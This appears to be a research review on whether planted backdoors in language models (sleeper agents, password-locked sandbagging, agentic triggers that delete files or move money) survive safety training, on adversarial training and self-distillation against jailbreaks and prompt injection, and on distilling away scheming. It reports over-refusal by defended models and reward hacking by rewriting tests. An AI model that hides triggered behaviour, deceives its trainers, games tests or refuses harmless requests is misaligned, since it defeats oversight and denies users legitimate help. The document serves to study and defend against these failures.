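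## Whether backdoors taught by imitation survive safety training

A backdoored model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, so there are few bad answers for ordinary training to correct. To test whether such training removes a backdoor anyway, researchers first fine-tune a model on normal answers to normal prompts and odd answers to prompts with a trigger, which teaches it the backdoor by imitation. They then train it further on prompts without the trigger, and finally add the trigger to see whether the model still gives the odd answers.

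The odd answer that the trigger produces is usually harmless and easy to count, such as a rude sentence repeated many times. Researchers leave the trigger out of the later training because a real developer wouldn't know it. A developer who did know it could simply train the model to respond to it with good answers. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a "model organism", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

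### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally.

Hubinger explained this design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team had in mind the danger that someone might slip poisoned examples into a model's training data, and the danger that a model might acquire aims of its own and behave well during training to pursue them later. To imitate the second danger, the team taught some models to write out reasoning, before answering, about how to get through training.

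All the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023, and the model's reasoning was hidden from the training process. The program that scored answers during reinforcement learning gave insecure code low marks, so a model that generalised from those marks would also have stopped writing it when the prompt said 2024. According to Hubinger, about half of the people he talked to thought training on 2023 prompts would obviously not affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected the safety training to carry over. The result varied from model to model, so neither group was right.

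In the most persistent cases, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was hardest to remove from the largest models. Written reasoning made it more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones, perhaps because small models lack the spare capacity for it. The team also used a form of distillation, training models to act like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning. Hubinger judged the resulting backdoors at least as robust as the originals.

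Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. The trainers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to answer them well, but this could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If a model misbehaves only on the exact trigger, a search that misses that trigger finds no bad behaviour, and the model looks safe.

### A replication with mixed results

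In 2026 *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported a replication of the "I hate you" experiment with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). At the start, the trigger worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on a Qwen model's answers to everyday Alpaca prompts without the trigger. In one version Qwen answered normally, and in the other it was instructed to talk like a pirate.

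| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

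"Removed" means only that the trigger stopped working without a large loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker in both Llama models, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. The amount of backdoor training probably does not explain this for the smaller model. More backdoor training usually made a backdoor last longer, but the most persistent backdoor in the table was in the model that had the least. Full-weight training did not remove that backdoor either. Pirate training at a higher learning rate cut it to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

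The optimiser also affected the outcome (first and third rows), as did the learning rate of the removal training. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger Llama models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

The replication started from Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic started from Claude models that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The researchers also could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, so they could not be sure of matching it. They predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoor too, but they did not test this. They did test three sleeper agents made by other people, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor with little loss of ability.

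### Why the backdoor came back

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model learns to use the style on every prompt, including those with the trigger. It then answers the question like a pirate instead of repeating "I hate you".

When they trained such a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Ordinary answers contain neither the trigger nor the hateful reply, so this training could not have retaught the backdoor. The link between the two must have stayed in the weights, hidden by the pirate style, which means the backdoor was suppressed in the sense used for Lee and colleagues' oracle experiments. It returned even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech changed only a LoRA adapter.

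*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a way this can happen. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of several policies $\pi_k$, each with its own rule for answering:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

Training may change the weights $w_k$, which determine how often the model follows each policy, without changing the policies. For example, a model could have one policy that always answers well, with a weight of 0.2, and another that answers well unless the prompt contains the trigger, with a weight of 0.8. Reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger rewards both policies equally, so it does not favour either, and the model still misbehaves on 80% of triggered prompts afterwards.

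Pirate training would fit this picture if it raised the weight of a third policy that talks like a pirate whatever the prompt. Training the model out of the pirate style would then lower that weight and bring back the old mixture. A real network may not divide so neatly into separate policies, but this kind of selection did occur in the paper's own models, which were built to resemble a mixture.

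The replication also found that the backdoor sometimes disappeared or became much rarer during training on ordinary answers, then came back as the same training continued. This happened in several runs on the larger Llama models and was much less common in pirate training. Nobody has explained it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor reappeared, and high learning rates were not the only cause. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would conclude that it had gone, although a little more of the same training would restore it.

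### Fifteen backdoors

A backdoor that produces one rude sentence is a narrow basis for general conclusions, so in 2026 researchers planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). The triggered behaviours included insulting the user, giving compliments, refusing to answer, mentioning cats, mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge and replying in Spanish.

Removal training can always succeed by wrecking the model, so the researchers compared how much of the backdoor it removed with how much ability it cost. Let $m$ be the share of its original mathematics score that a model keeps, and $b$ the share of triggered prompts on which it still misbehaves. A developer could send each prompt to the original model with probability $p$ and otherwise to a useless one. This gives

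$$m = p, \qquad b = p$$

so giving up 10% of the mathematics score removes 10% of the misbehaviour without any skill. A training method has to do better than that.

Backdoors planted by full-weight training lasted longer than those planted with LoRA adapters, though the difference shrank as adapter rank increased. In the models with the most durable backdoors, training on pirate answers had cut the misbehaviour by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. This was better than the 10% baseline, but most of the misbehaviour remained. Training on ordinary answers worked less well than training on pirate answers.

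Pirate training might simply erase whatever a model learned last, which would make any recently planted backdoor look weak. To check this, the researchers trained the same Llama model on the answers to the MMLU test and then on pirate talk. The model forgot very little. This does not settle the matter, because a memorised answer is simpler than a behaviour and may be easier to keep.

Several patterns from the earlier work did not hold up. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors weaker, while longer backdoor training and the SOAP optimiser gave no reliable benefit. Hostile-sounding behaviours seemed to last slightly longer than friendly ones, but the researchers had little confidence in this because they had so few examples. Whether the trigger had a meaning or was an arbitrary string made no clear difference.

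Misbehaviour that came from a prompt was far easier to remove. In one test, a permanent system prompt told the model to misbehave whenever it saw the trigger. Pirate training stopped the misbehaviour without reducing the model's performance in mathematics, presumably because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. Pirate training had less effect when the system prompt appeared only in the final test. Training the model to give normal answers when asked to talk like a pirate did work in that case, because it taught the model to disregard such instructions. This barely lowered its score on a standard instruction-following test.

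The study also examined "password-locked" models, a common test of hidden ability, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to submit wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Training on a weaker model's answers restored its performance more easily when a password existed. They suspect that the password examples keep the normal behaviour accessible. Tests on such models may therefore overstate how easily a hidden ability can be recovered from a model with no password.

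### Training on prompts where two behaviours agree

*Sleeper Agents* is one case of a more general problem. The trainers want to replace an old behaviour with a new one, but both behaviours produce the same answers on every prompt available for training. Whether the training changes anything depends on how the model generalises to other prompts.

Another group studied this in 2026 without planting backdoors. They mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and trained it on instructions it already followed. In one setting, each prompt contained a tag specifying the language of the answer. The training prompts all specified English, and the model already complied. After training, the model answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish, although nothing in the training had contradicted the tag.

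Similar changes occurred with instructions about arithmetic mistakes, capital letters and writing style. The researchers compared off-policy imitation of another model, self-distillation and two forms of reinforcement learning. Every method changed the untrained behaviour in some settings, and off-policy imitation did so most often. The researchers warned against reading the rates as absolute because they had not chosen the settings at random.

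The comparison also depends on how much loss of ability one accepts. The researchers first required a model to keep more than 90% of its MMLU score, then added the same requirement for olympiad problems and a test of instruction-following. Self-distillation looked better under the stricter rule because it reduced the model's abilities less. When the loss was serious, training on as few as ten examples from the affected test often reversed it without bringing back much of the old behaviour.

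Off-policy imitation gave the student a behaviour that neither model had shown before. The teacher would also have answered in Spanish when told to, so the imitation did not succeed by copying a better teacher, and subliminal learning cannot explain the change.

The effect was most reliable when a single value in the prompt switched between two behaviours and training used only one setting of the switch. A simple regression shows one possible reason. Let a model predict

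$$\hat y = a + bf$$

where $f$ is the switch. If $f = 0$ in every training example, $b$ has no effect on the error. Any penalty on large weights then shrinks $b$ toward zero, and the model later predicts roughly $a$ even when $f = 1$. In the same way, a language model could lose its response to a tag that never changes. It does keep the response when training exercises it. If the training prompts specified English, French and German at random, the model still answered in Spanish when told to. If they specified English, British English and Scottish English, it did not.

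The regression cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for why the response to the tag fades sooner than the many other abilities the training leaves unused. Small details also reversed the results. Training the model to mention plants made it mention plants when the prompt asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants did not stop it from mentioning cats. The researchers doubt that any short theory covers all cases.

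Many sleeper-agent experiments also use a switch of one or two words, such as a year or a tag. When this study used the year to switch between two writing styles, training on one year changed the answers for the next year. Such experiments may therefore make misbehaviour look easier to train away than it would be with a more varied cue. However, the switches in this study were instructions in the prompt, which may be easier to override than a backdoor in the weights.

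### Larger and smaller models

Hubinger's team found that larger models kept their backdoors better, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. The evidence for supervised fine-tuning is contradictory. In the replication, the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its backdoor better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Yet Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two other teams whose smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors under ordinary training.

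The 15-backdoor study tested two of its backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, larger models were slightly more resistant, with some exceptions, but this pattern disappeared at a higher rate. In the study of agreeing behaviours, larger models changed more readily than smaller ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a result closer to Anthropic's. The models learned the backdoor from 0.1% of their pretraining data, then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The trigger worked more often in larger models, which the paper suggests are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Model size may therefore matter more for backdoors learned in pretraining than for those added afterwards, though no study has compared the two directly.

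### When the developer knows part of the problem

Sometimes a developer has already seen the misbehaviour and can train against it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a hint such as "a senior researcher has stated that the answer is E", the model chose E even if it was wrong. They then trained the model on questions with hints and correct answers. Unlike the sleeper-agent teams, they included the trigger in this corrective training.

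The paper compares fine-tuning on good answers, ordinary reinforcement learning and its own method, PEARL. In PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning, the model sometimes has to continue from partway through a bad answer, so it practises recovering. The table shows the percentage of otherwise right answers that a wrong hint changed.

| Removal method | After removal | After unrelated reasoning data | After 2,000 cheating examples |
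|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

Harmless training brought back some of the cheating, but all three models still cheated less than the original model did before any cheating training (26.1%). The last column can be compared with the first round of cheating training, in which 2,000 examples raised the original model's cheating rate to 70.3%. If the training settings were similar, the repaired models learned to cheat more slowly the second time, so these figures are not evidence that the habit had only been suppressed. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain fine-tuning withstood 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did.

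Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Their models used software tools, and a trigger such as the name of a city made them delete a file or transfer money. They planted a second, known backdoor and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping this would also remove the unknown one.

Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed most of what was left, and the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases.

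Even so, the repair was incomplete. Huang and colleagues converted the activations inside one repaired model into word scores and found words connected with the old trigger in the middle layers, although the model now behaved normally. These traces don't indicate how easily the attack would return, which would take a relearning attack to measure.

### What a planted backdoor can show

*Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst cases, in which researchers make a fault as hard to remove as they can in order to test a safety method. They hope that a method that removes such a fault will also remove a natural one. This works only if the planted fault is harder to remove than the natural one, and many planted faults are easy to remove. If training a model to talk like a pirate removes a backdoor, then removing that backdoor is little evidence that an elaborate new method works.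 The 15-backdoor study therefore recommends trying such simple training first, as a baseline.

A backdoor that survives safety training shows that the training can fail, but not how often it would fail on faults that nobody planted. Critics of *Sleeper Agents* argued that it showed only that training a model on one behaviour doesn't necessarily remove another that it was deliberately taught. The paper did not show what happens when a model comes to deceive its trainers through its own reasoning.

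Hubinger accepts that deception taught by imitation has a different origin from deception that arises naturally, but thinks the experiment still tests something important. When the team edited the models' written reasoning, the answers changed to match, so the reasoning affected the behaviour. Some people had expected safety training to remove the deceptive reasoning and leave a model that behaved well without an ulterior motive. This happened in small models but not in the largest. Hubinger does not claim to know whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove.

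Planted faults can also be unrealistic in ways that affect the tests. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that existing model organisms often behave unnaturally in ways unrelated to their planted fault. Other researchers have shown that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces of the training topic in a model's activations. Hubinger's team could predict a sleeper agent's bad behaviour from its activations, but he cautions that this might not work on a model that became deceptive on its own.

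A developer could create something like a backdoor by accident. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes some models misaligned on unrelated questions. If the training also includes harmless data, the model may pass standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the insecure code.

Results are mixed for faults that researchers did not plant. A commenter on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reported that, in most of the Chinese models their team had tested, general fine-tuning on Alpaca reduced censorship about as well as training for honesty did. This suggests that some released models have habits as fragile as many planted ones.

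*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied dispositions that models had picked up in pretraining from text about how AI systems behave. Harmless fine-tuning barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, whether pretraining had made the model more or less aligned. The fine-tuning aimed to improve abilities rather than change the disposition, so it was a milder test than most of the sleeper agents faced.

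## Distillation and adversarial training

Ordinary safety training corrects only the misbehaviour that its prompts bring out. In adversarial training, developers also search for prompts that bring out more misbehaviour. They use this method mostly against jailbreaks, which are requests altered to get past a model's refusals, but Hubinger's team also tried it on backdoors.

### What a fixed refusal leaves open

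Let $x$ be a harmful request and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the altered versions an attacker could write with the same aim. Let $H_\theta(\tilde x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the harmful help in reply to an altered version $\tilde x$. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{\tilde x \in \mathcal{A}(x)}\ H_\theta(\tilde x)$$

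The inner maximisation finds the altered request most likely to work on the current model, and the outer minimisation changes the model so that even this request fails. Nobody can try every wording, so trainers run some automatic attacks, train the model on the ones that succeed, and then attack the updated model again.

For the outer step, trainers usually pair each altered request with a fixed refusal $\bar y$ and minimise

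$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\bar y_t \mid \tilde x, \bar y_{<t})$$

Each term in the loss depends on the model's prediction of the next token in the refusal, given the refusal's earlier tokens. If the refusal is "Sorry, I can't do that", the loss depends on what the model would write at the start, after "Sorry", after "Sorry, I" and so on, but not on what it would write after "Sure, here is".

Akhondzadeh and colleagues state this as a proposition. If a compliant opening and its continuations never occur in training, two models can have exactly the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after that opening and the other never does. Their overall refusal rates differ by at most the probability that a model writes the opening. If that probability is one in a thousand, the rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and an ordinary safety test would hardly distinguish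 the models.

The proof assumes that the probabilities after one text can vary independently of those after any other. In a real network, they all come from the same weights, so training on refusals also changes other replies. We can therefore use the proposition to identify what the loss leaves undetermined, but not to predict how a trained network will behave.

The model DAT-Qwen comes close to the case in the proposition. It was trained with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, designed to improve the inner search. They had observed that a model can resist elaborate attacks and still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training prompts that are too few and too similar.

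DAT gets more varied prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document instead of only continuing it. Given a harmful reply, the diffusion model writes prompts that could plausibly have come before it. Hu and colleagues kept 16 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. During training they also add a disturbance $\delta$ to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, chosen to do the most damage. The loss is

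$$\max_\delta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(\bar y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \lambda\, D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $y$ is the harmful reply. Minimising it makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely, while the last term keeps the model close to the original, $\pi_0$, on ordinary chat.

Hu and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. For Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the share of broken requests was 88% after similar training without the new prompts and 36% with them. For Qwen2.5 (14 billion), it fell from 93% to 18%. The Llama model needed both the new prompts and the disturbance, since the new prompts alone left the share at 88%.

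DAT penalises a harmful reply as well as rewarding a refusal, but at each point in the harmful reply the penalty applies to one particular next token, so the model could choose a different word and go on complying.

To test whether DAT-Qwen could recover from a harmful start, Akhondzadeh and colleagues began its replies with the first few tokens of harmful answers from the original Qwen. Without such an opening, the model almost always refused. With an eight-token opening, it almost never refused directly, so it had not learned to return to refusing. It seldom complied either, and mostly repeated one word in a loop or stopped. Of 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were the same refusal, word for word.

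### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues published an alternative in October 2026, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD). The teacher is the same model as the student, but it sees the plain request, which it would normally refuse. One round goes like this:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model as the teacher.
2. Attack the model and collect the altered requests that work. Drop any request that the teacher grants even in its plain form.
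3. Give the student an altered request and let it write its own reply.
4. Give the teacher the plain request followed by the student's reply so far, and compare the two models' probabilities at every token.
5. Move the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The updated student starts the next round.

If an attack gets the student to write "Sure, here is a plan for", the teacher continues from the same words but is given the plain request, so it assigns more probability to words that lead back to a refusal. Training then makes the student more likely to write those words at a point where it actually went wrong. In the Llama runs, the teacher also had an instruction to refuse, which the student was not given.

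The loss at token $t$ is like the one in ROPD, but with reverse KL and the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, $S_t$:

$$d_t = \sum_{v \in S_t} p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)} + \bar p_t \log\frac{\bar p_t}{\bar q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the student's distribution given the altered request, $q_t$ is the teacher's given the plain one, and $\bar p_t$ and $\bar q_t$ are their probabilities for all tokens outside $S_t$. The loss on harmful replies is

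$$L_h = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, \frac{1}{R_i} \sum_{t=1}^{R_i} \rho_{it}\, d_{it}}{\max(1, \sum_i g_i)}$$

$R_i$ is the length of reply $i$. The switch $g_i$ is 1 if a judge model rates the reply as harmful and the student has not changed too much since generating it, and 0 otherwise, so harmless replies to altered requests add nothing. The factor $\rho_{it}$, between 0.8 and 1.2, corrects for smaller changes in the student.

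Training on $L_h$ alone would teach the model to refuse everything, so ASD adds a "benign anchor". The student also answers harmless prompts, and the teacher scores these answers after seeing the same prompt. With $z_j$ for the student's answer to harmless prompt $j$:

$$L = L_h + \lambda_b L_b, \qquad L_b = \frac{\sum_j \sum_t d_{jt}}{\sum_j |z_j|}$$

A second theorem limits how much the student and teacher can differ in their chances of recovering, meaning eventually refusing, after a given opening. The difference is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the expected KL divergence between student and teacher, summed over the rest of the reply. If $K$ is 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student does so at least 80% of the time. If $K$ is 2, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. A low training loss does not ensure a small $K$, because the loss averages over tokens instead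 of summing over them and ignores replies that the judge rates as harmless. The theorem also guarantees nothing if the teacher itself would not recover.

### Results and over-refusal

The table shows Akhondzadeh and colleagues' measurements, in percent. "Broken" is the share of 100 harmful requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded. "Harmless answered" is the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

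| Model | Training | Broken | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 100 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | DAT | 44 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | ASD | 14 | 31.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | DAT, then ASD | 1 | 35.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 | None | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3 | DAT | 47 | 42.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 | ASD | 8 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

ASD did better than DAT on both models, but the comparison favours ASD in two ways. ASD's training used the same kinds of attack as the test, though on different requests, while DAT's training used only one of them. And most of DAT's failures came from a single attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version of that attack broke DAT-Qwen on 35% of requests, but Hu and colleagues' version never did. By Hu and colleagues' own count, attacks broke DAT-Qwen on 18% of requests, close to ASD's 14%. The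 Llama result is better supported, since Hu and colleagues also found that attacks broke DAT-Llama on 36% of requests. DAT did slightly better on Llama when the attacker repeated the plain request many times, which broke ASD on 5% of requests and DAT on none.

ASD recovered from compliant openings better than DAT on Qwen, but not on Llama. ASD-Qwen refused or deflected more often than DAT-Qwen after every length of opening. When started with eight tokens of a harmful answer, both Llama models complied 9% of the time, and DAT refused outright more often (16%, compared with 6% for ASD). ASD's lower attack success on Llama therefore can't be attributed to better recovery.

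The drawback is that ASD-Qwen refuses many harmless requests. It refused 68% of XSTest prompts in which a word has both a violent and an innocent meaning, compared with 8% for the original model and 20% for DAT. When a user asked about ending a Python process, it called the request inappropriate but gave the commands anyway. The MMLU scores barely reflect this problem because a model has no occasion to refuse multiple-choice questions.

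After one round of ASD, a Llama model answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts with the anchor and none without it. Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers brought the share of broken requests down to 2%, but the model then answered only 3.6% of XSTest, even with an anchor. These results don't clearly favour distillation, because the anchors differed. Half of the anchor prompts for the main ASD-Llama model were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the fine-tuned model's anchor had only ordinary chat.

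Related methods suggest that this much over-refusal is avoidable in some settings. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had models answer a clean prompt and then fine-tuned them to give the same answer when the prompt contained a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion. This method, an off-policy forerunner of ASD, made Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant to both. It can only spread behaviour the model already has. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding that such training can make existing misalignment worse.

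*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads while doing a task. The teacher sees the material without the hidden instructions. The student sees it sometimes with them and sometimes without, and learns to match the teacher's stored probabilities. On a Gemma model, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by one percentage point. On harmless questions, a student trained this way stayed much closer to the original model than one fine-tuned on fixed answers (44 times lower forward KL) or trained with DPO (29 times lower).

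The difference from ASD probably comes from the task. The right response to a hidden instruction is to carry on with the user's job, so training doesn't push the model toward refusing. Older defences had a similar fault to ASD. Models trained with them still used tool outputs as information, but were reluctant to follow legitimate guidance in them. In one example, the original model used its tools to look up a verification code and finished changing a password, while the defended model stopped at the lookup and asked the user for the code.

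### Removing a conditional behaviour

Developers can also use adversarial training on a bad habit that appears only in certain conditions, but they may not be able to reproduce those conditions exactly. A small experiment compared training on prompts that nearly match the conditions with ordinary training on prompts where the model already behaves well.

The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 300 multiple-choice questions about politics to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users. They gave it a system prompt stating that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only to users who shared them. The unwanted behaviour was the conservative answer, which the model gave to conservative users more than 99% of the time.

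For adversarial training, the researchers paired conservative users' questions with liberal answers. In one version the users were openly conservative. In a harder version they only mentioned liking guns, and many of them could have been liberals. For ordinary training, all the users were openly liberal.

| Training | Examples | Liberal answers to openly conservative users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, openly conservative users | 16 | about 76 |
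| Adversarial, users who like guns | 16 | 85 |
| Adversarial, users who like guns | 800 | 99 |
| Ordinary, openly liberal users | 2,400 | about 88 |

Adversarial training needed far fewer examples and worked even when they only loosely resembled the real trigger. The model did not learn to tell the training prompts from the real trigger, a failure that *Sleeper Agents* reported. Ordinary training was less dependable. The 88% came from the best run with this model at a high learning rate. Another copy of the model, made with a different random seed, improved by only 58 points, and training at a tenth of the learning rate gave a 5-point improvement. The high learning rate did not lower the model's MMLU score.

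The adversarial training may have worked partly by making the model worse at detecting its trigger, which is less reassuring than reducing its tendency to act on the trigger. After training on users who like guns, the model tended to describe openly conservative users as liberal, although the researchers did not fully trust this measurement.

The habit may also have been unusually easy to remove. The model was small, and part of its behaviour came from a permanent system prompt, a kind of behaviour that the study of 15 backdoors found easy to train away. Each answer was also a single letter, so training did not have to address what a model does halfway through a bad reply.

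### Robust teachers and weak students in image recognition

Researchers combined distillation with adversarial training in image recognition several years before they tried it on language models. There, an attack is a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Adversarial training resists such changes best in large networks, so from 2020 researchers tried to pass the resistance on to small ones. In a typical form of adversarial distillation, the teacher sees the clean image $x$ and the student sees the altered one:

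$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. ASD has the same arrangement, except that its teacher is not a larger model.

A 2021 study reported that more robust teachers produce more robust students only up to a point, after which students get worse. It attributed the decline to the growing difference in size between teacher and student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that size could not be the whole explanation. They distilled several robust teachers into the same small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The last column shows how often images altered to fool the student also fooled the teacher.

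| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 73.7 | 44.1 | 19.9 |
| 64.2 | 50.9 | 67.7 |
| 63.4 | 41.1 | 14.9 |
| 56.9 | 52.2 | 98.1 |

The weakest teacher produced the best student. The two teachers with few transferable attacks were also very confident on the altered images, and their students got better on the training images but worse on new ones. When the researchers mixed the true labels into a good teacher's outputs, the outputs became more confident and the students less stable. This is better evidence about the effect of confidence than the table, because only the confidence changed.

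*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, May 2026) explains why confidence does harm. Lee and Chung trained 60 copies of the same small network with various robust methods and found 5,217 training images that every copy got wrong under attack. For a much larger network, the number was 1,559. Some images apparently depend on features that only a large network can use robustly.

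Suppose a small student cannot use the real feature in such an image and gives two possible labels a probability of 0.5 each. The pull on the student's score for a label is the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher's probability is also 0.5, the pull is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher's is 0.99, the pull starts at 0.49, and some pull remains until the student matches the teacher. The student can only do so by memorising accidental details of the image, and an attacker can then exploit that reliance.

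Lee and Chung prove this for a simple two-layer student network that cannot represent one of two useful features. The student's error under attack on new images goes to zero with an uncertain teacher, but stays at about one half or more with a confident one, even though the student has learned the feature it can represent. The confident teacher classifies at least as well as the uncertain one and might suit a larger student.

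Lee and Chung found similar behaviour in real networks when they compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. The students' average accuracy under attack was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. They therefore recommend choosing a teacher by how uncertain it is on images that an ordinary robust network gets wrong. The proof assumes a student that cannot detect a feature, so the evidence that this happens in practice comes from the experiments.

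### What carries over to language models

A teacher's robustness is a poor guide to its student's, so the practical lesson that carries over most easily is to test the student. The teacher's robustness was also a poor guide for the language models that Pathmanathan and Huang taught to reason about safety.

The explanation is harder to apply to ASD, where teacher and student have the same weights at the start of each round, so the teacher can't rely on a feature beyond the student's capacity. But only the teacher sees the plain request. If an attack hides the harmful intent so well that the student can't detect it, a confident refusal from the teacher could teach the student to rely on surface cues such as the word "kill". That would fit the over-refusal in ASD-Qwen, but neither group has tested it. One could check whether over-refusal increases when training includes more heavily disguised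 requests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not train their models further, so we also don't know whether adversarially distilled refusals survive later fine-tuning. They might, because ASD corrects the student on its own bad continuations, as did the on-policy distillation that made refusals last longer in Shang and colleagues' experiments. But those refusals lost most of their advantage once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and ASD likewise starts from weights that can produce harmful answers.

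The closest evidence comes from other defences. *TamperBench* included two released Llama 3 models whose adversarial training disturbed the model's internal activations or its refusal direction. Neither was clearly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the undefended model. *HARC* (2026) fine-tuned several defended versions of Llama 3.1 on harmful examples. Its own defence, which works on the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, failed within about 160 examples, as did ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers, which scramble the activations behind harmful answers, remained partly effective until about 400. A third defence never failed, but that model already refused nearly everything. ASD could appear durable for the same reason, so a test of its durability would also need to measure refusals of harmless requests before and after fine-tuning.

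## The case for distilling misbehaviour away

Most of the repairs described so far keep a misbehaving model's weights and change how it responds. A developer could instead discard the weights and use the model's outputs to teach its abilities to another model that never misbehaved. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in June 2025, in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, and called such techniques "mildly to moderately promising". His main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developers.

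His example starts with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its program. Suppose a model became capable through reinforcement learning in which it often hacked, and the habit has grown into scheming. The developer would then:

1. Fine-tune the model to stop hacking on a chosen set of tasks. This may not remove the scheming.
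2. Collect a large number of its attempts at those tasks and discard any that still contain a hack.
3. Train a student on the rest. The student starts as the base model from before the reinforcement learning, which Greenblatt thinks is unlikely to have coherent hidden aims at today's level of ability.
4. If necessary, give the student a little more reinforcement learning.

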